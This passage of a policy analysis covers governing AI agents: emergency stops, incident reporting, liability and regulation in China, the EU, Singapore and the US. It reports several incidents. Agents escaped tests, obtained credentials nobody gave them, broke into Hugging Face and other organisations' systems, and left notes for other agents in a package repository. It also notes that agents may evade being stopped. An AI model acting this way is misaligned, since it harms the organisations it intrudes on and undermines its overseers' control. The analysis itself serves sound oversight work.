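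No single scheme yet covers agents across borders. Zhu notes that international protocols such as MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, have not produced a consensus. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects, has started an association for agent standards, and Huawei has joined. Geopolitechs warns that China and the United States could otherwise end up with incompatible systems. Agents would then be harder to trace between the two countries, but a cascading failure would also have fewer links through which to spread.

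### The power to interrupt an agent

An emergency stop looks like a matter of engineering, but Perez argues that it is mainly a legal and institutional one. Perez sets out four questions that any rule on stopping has to answer:

- what people can physically or technically interrupt, and how quickly
- who has the authority to do it
- what evidence is enough to justify it
- whose knowledge counts in making and reviewing the decision

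All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. Anyone can see a trapped passenger, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is usually safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the parts down in order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. AI agents can present all these difficulties at once, and they may also get around attempts to stop them.

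An agent's "safe state" can be hard to define, even in a bakery. Suppose someone stops the payment agent just after the bank has sent €4,200 to the mill but before the agent has recorded the payment. When the agent restarts, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. A good stop procedure would block new payments, let the agent or ordinary software finish the records, and then cut off the agent's access. During an intrusion there is no time for that, so the company would have to revoke the agent's credentials immediately and sort out the accounts later.

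The withdrawal of two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 shows that legal questions about stopping an AI system can go unanswered even when the company has the technical means to stop it. The US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security and a known way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a new filter. Anthropic disputed the government's evidence and wanted a statutory process for such decisions. The government had used an export-control order because no American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

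To find out how often anyone stops harmful AI, Perez had language models from two rival developers independently code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases Perez analysed, no one stopped the AI. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of false information and economic harm, and mostly the technical ability to stop in cases of physical harm and agentic systems. The 80% figure may be too high for AI in general, because a fault that someone stops early is less likely to be reported as an incident.

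Perez also examined 40 laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when to restart. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and access for supervisors and independent evaluators to the necessary evidence. Perez also proposes measures to prepare for stops that fail, such as backup channels.

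Of the instruments discussed here, this one comes closest to stopping a cascade between organisations, because a company that hosts a model or supplies its computing power can cut off agents at many deployers at once. The June order took effect worldwide, but only because Anthropic could not limit it. An order to a developer does not reach copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines. Cutting off a model can also cause harm, because a hospital may be using the same one as a fraudster. Perez therefore wants the law to weigh the danger of stopping too much against the danger of stopping too little.

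### Incident reporting

A report can help other organisations only if they receive it before the same fault affects them. In the Drift theft, Cloudflare's customers heard of the breach three weeks after it began. An earlier warning would have given them more time to replace any stolen keys, though no reporting rule could have prevented the copying, which took only minutes.

Existing duties mostly cover harm that has already happened. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that leaves a note for other agents in a package repository causes none of these harms. OpenAI's agents left such a note two months before they entered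 Hugging Face's systems, and learning of it then would have given outsiders a more useful warning than the report that came after the break-in.

A duty to report such near misses would also have drawbacks. Companies would have to decide which of many odd events to report, and supervisors would have to read the reports. Published details of an unfixed flaw can also help attackers. A workable rule might require a quick, confidential report to the supplier and to organisations that share the affected component, and a public account after the fix. The Implementation Opinions propose something similar for China, with mechanisms for sharing information and early warnings about agents' supply chains.

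Incident reports have to cross borders to stop a cascade that spreads between countries. If a European company reports a faulty tool to a European supervisor, an Australian bakery that uses the same tool won't learn of the fault unless the supervisor or the supplier passes the warning on. The supplier usually has the customer list, so it can warn customers fastest, but it may be reluctant because the warning could become evidence against it in court.

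### The dispute over liability

When an agent causes damage, developers can point to deployers and deployers can point to developers. Both have a reasonable case.

Developers can argue that they do not know how customers will use a model. The bakery chose to connect the agent to its bank account and to let payments under €5,000 through without review. It also benefits from the agent's work. Thousands of other deployers may use the same model without trouble. A developer that had to pay for every customer's careless settings would have to restrict the model for everyone or charge much more.

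Deployers can answer that they cannot examine the model. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, give several reasons why the risks remain hidden from deployers. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not know that they have created a risk. The fault may also come from how two suppliers' products interact, and appear only when somebody uses them together. The bakery cannot retrain a model that misreads decimal commas, or guard against a weakness that nobody has told it about.

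Legal liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. This test is difficult to apply to agents because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. If neither the developer nor the deployer could have predicted the step that caused the damage, the victim may bear the loss.

One answer is to treat the agent's acts as those of whoever uses it. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which makes the user responsible unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the bakery's agent ordered 40 tonnes of flour instead of the usual 400 kilos, the bakery would normally be bound by the order, but probably not if the mill knew its customer well enough to realise that the order was a mistake. A white paper by Chinese legal scholars similarly holds that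 humans bear final responsibility and that companies must not use an agent's autonomy as an excuse, according to CCTV News' *《智能体服务健康发展的法治十原则》白皮书发布* (2026). This rules out blaming the agent but does not settle which humans should pay.

Product law puts more of the burden on suppliers. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even without proof of fault. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so the bakery could not use it to recover an overpayment.

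Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated company that uses the agent primarily responsible, and give the others a share that reflects their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is more convincing than holding one party responsible for everything, because the same overpayment can have different causes. If the bakery had switched off its approval limit, it was best placed to prevent the loss. If an update to the model made 400 companies overpay on the same morning, only the developer could have fixed it for all of them. But a court needs good records to tell these cases apart, and a small bakery may not be able to afford the lawsuit.

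Liability helps prevent accidents only by giving someone a reason to pay for precautions. Suppose a check costs €20,000 a year and prevents a 5% annual chance of a €1 million loss, most of which would fall on other companies. The check is worth having because it avoids an average loss of €50,000 a year. But a deployer liable for 30% of the loss would save only €15,000 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to buy the check. A deployer liable for the full loss has a reason to buy it, unless it has only €200,000 to lose, because then it would save an average of just €10,000 a year.

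That last figure matters for cascades because their total damage can far exceed the assets of the company that started them. Victims in other countries also have to find the right defendant and get a judgment enforced abroad. In the open tier, they may never find out whose agent caused the harm. Liability can therefore make the first failure in a cascade less likely, but it cannot interrupt a cascade already under way.

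### What public rules require of actions

Many rules on generative AI concern content. Officials in Beijing, for example, enforce visible and hidden labels on AI-generated material and removed 92,800 items of prohibited information in a 2026 campaign, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026). An agent that complies with all such rules could still take a harmful action, such as deleting a company's accounts.

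China's Implementation Opinions call for limits on the decisions an agent may make on its own, controls on its behaviour, and ways to detect, block and recover from improper actions. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace regulator and the sector's own regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment uses would rely more on self-assessment and the platforms' own rules.

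The Opinions are a policy document and do not by themselves create enforceable duties for companies. Their Chinese title includes the term "implementation opinions" (*shishi yijian*), and the opening of the text, which Sinocism reproduces in Chinese and English, says their purpose is to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes them as a "concrete measure" (*juti jucuo*) for carrying out that policy. The security and governance provisions set no fines or starting date and refer back to existing laws. Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer whose views appear in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, expects legislation to follow.

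The interim measures on human-like interactive services, which cover AI companions, apply from 15 July 2026. One AI-assisted note wrongly described the Opinions as enforceable from that date. The Opinions may still have considerable influence, because Chinese ministries, local governments and state-owned companies act on such documents. Beijing has since announced that it will explore tiered supervision of agents. In November the industry ministry tightened control over which devices with built-in agents may connect to telecoms networks, and its notice covers the AI inside a device as well as the hardware, according to CNFOL's *中经评论：划界立规引导AI健康发展* (2026).

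Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is voluntary guidance for companies. It recommends that they limit an agent's access to tools and data and decide in advance which steps need human approval. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one, though the advice for a business such as a bakery would be much the same in both countries.

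The EU AI Act is binding and includes some duties about actions. People must be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. Deployers must suspend such a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez criticises the Act for not settling who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. The high-risk category also depends on how a system is used, so many agents will fall outside it, probably including a bakery's payment agent.

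Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December over agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Act would apply to agents that companies sell but not to the tests in which the most serious known intrusions began.

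The United States relies more on voluntary standards. In its risk management framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to have ways of deactivating AI systems that do not perform as intended. In February 2026, NIST announced a separate initiative on agent standards that emphasises security and agents' ability to work with one another. A presidential order that took effect in June recognises the risks of agents, according to Perez, but rules out using its main provisions to require government approval of new models. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July.

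| Measure | Legal force | Main demands on agents' actions | Effect on a cascade between organisations or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | Policy document | Limits on autonomous decisions, with testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | Could help within China if regulators add binding rules |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Limited access to tools, and approval of important steps | Protects companies that adopt it |
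| EU AI Act | Binding | A way to stop high-risk systems, and suspension when deployers see a risk | Could remove a model from the EU market, but probably too late for a fast cascade |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Ways to deactivate a system | Depends on what each organisation sets up |

None of these measures gives one authority the power to stop an agent in several countries. At most, they could ensure in advance that each organisation along the route of a fast cascade can stop its own part of it.

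### Limits on agents or a more resilient society

Some people want to slow or restrict the technology. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez notes that these proposals address how fast companies develop AI but leave open how to stop a system that is already running.

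According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts believe that computing quotas, spending ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms can contain agents, and that the most catastrophic forecasts are exaggerated. The July incident is evidence against relying on permissions alone, because the agents obtained credentials and access that nobody had given them. A spending ceiling that a bank enforces is harder for an agent to get around than a rule inside its own test environment.

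Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on advances in capability, though they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For agents, resilience would include backups, quick detection of intruders and services that can continue without AI.

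The case for resilience is strongest when a cascade crosses borders, because resilience does not depend on a treaty or on the cooperation of the agent's developer. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is protected whether the fault came from a local supplier, a foreign state or an agent that nobody can identify. Hugging Face locked the agents out before it knew whose they were. However, no backup can reverse the theft of its credentials and private code.

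Those who want limits can also argue that agents improve faster than institutions can build resilience. A hospital needs months to train its staff in manual procedures, while a developer can release a new model to all its customers in a day. If the first serious cascade happens before the fallbacks are ready, only limits on what agents can do will reduce the damage. But limits only work on those who comply with them, and criminals can use open-weight models without a developer's permission.

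The two approaches are compatible, and Perez's proposal combines them. The disagreement is mainly about where to spend money and political effort first. Limits should come first for actions that nobody can undo, such as disclosing medical records, because resilience can do little afterwards. For interrupted services, more of the money should go to fallbacks, since they also help when the cause is a storm or an ordinary software fault. Companies will not maintain fallbacks unless separate rules require them, because a company that pays every year for a manual system it rarely uses has higher costs than a competitor that does not.
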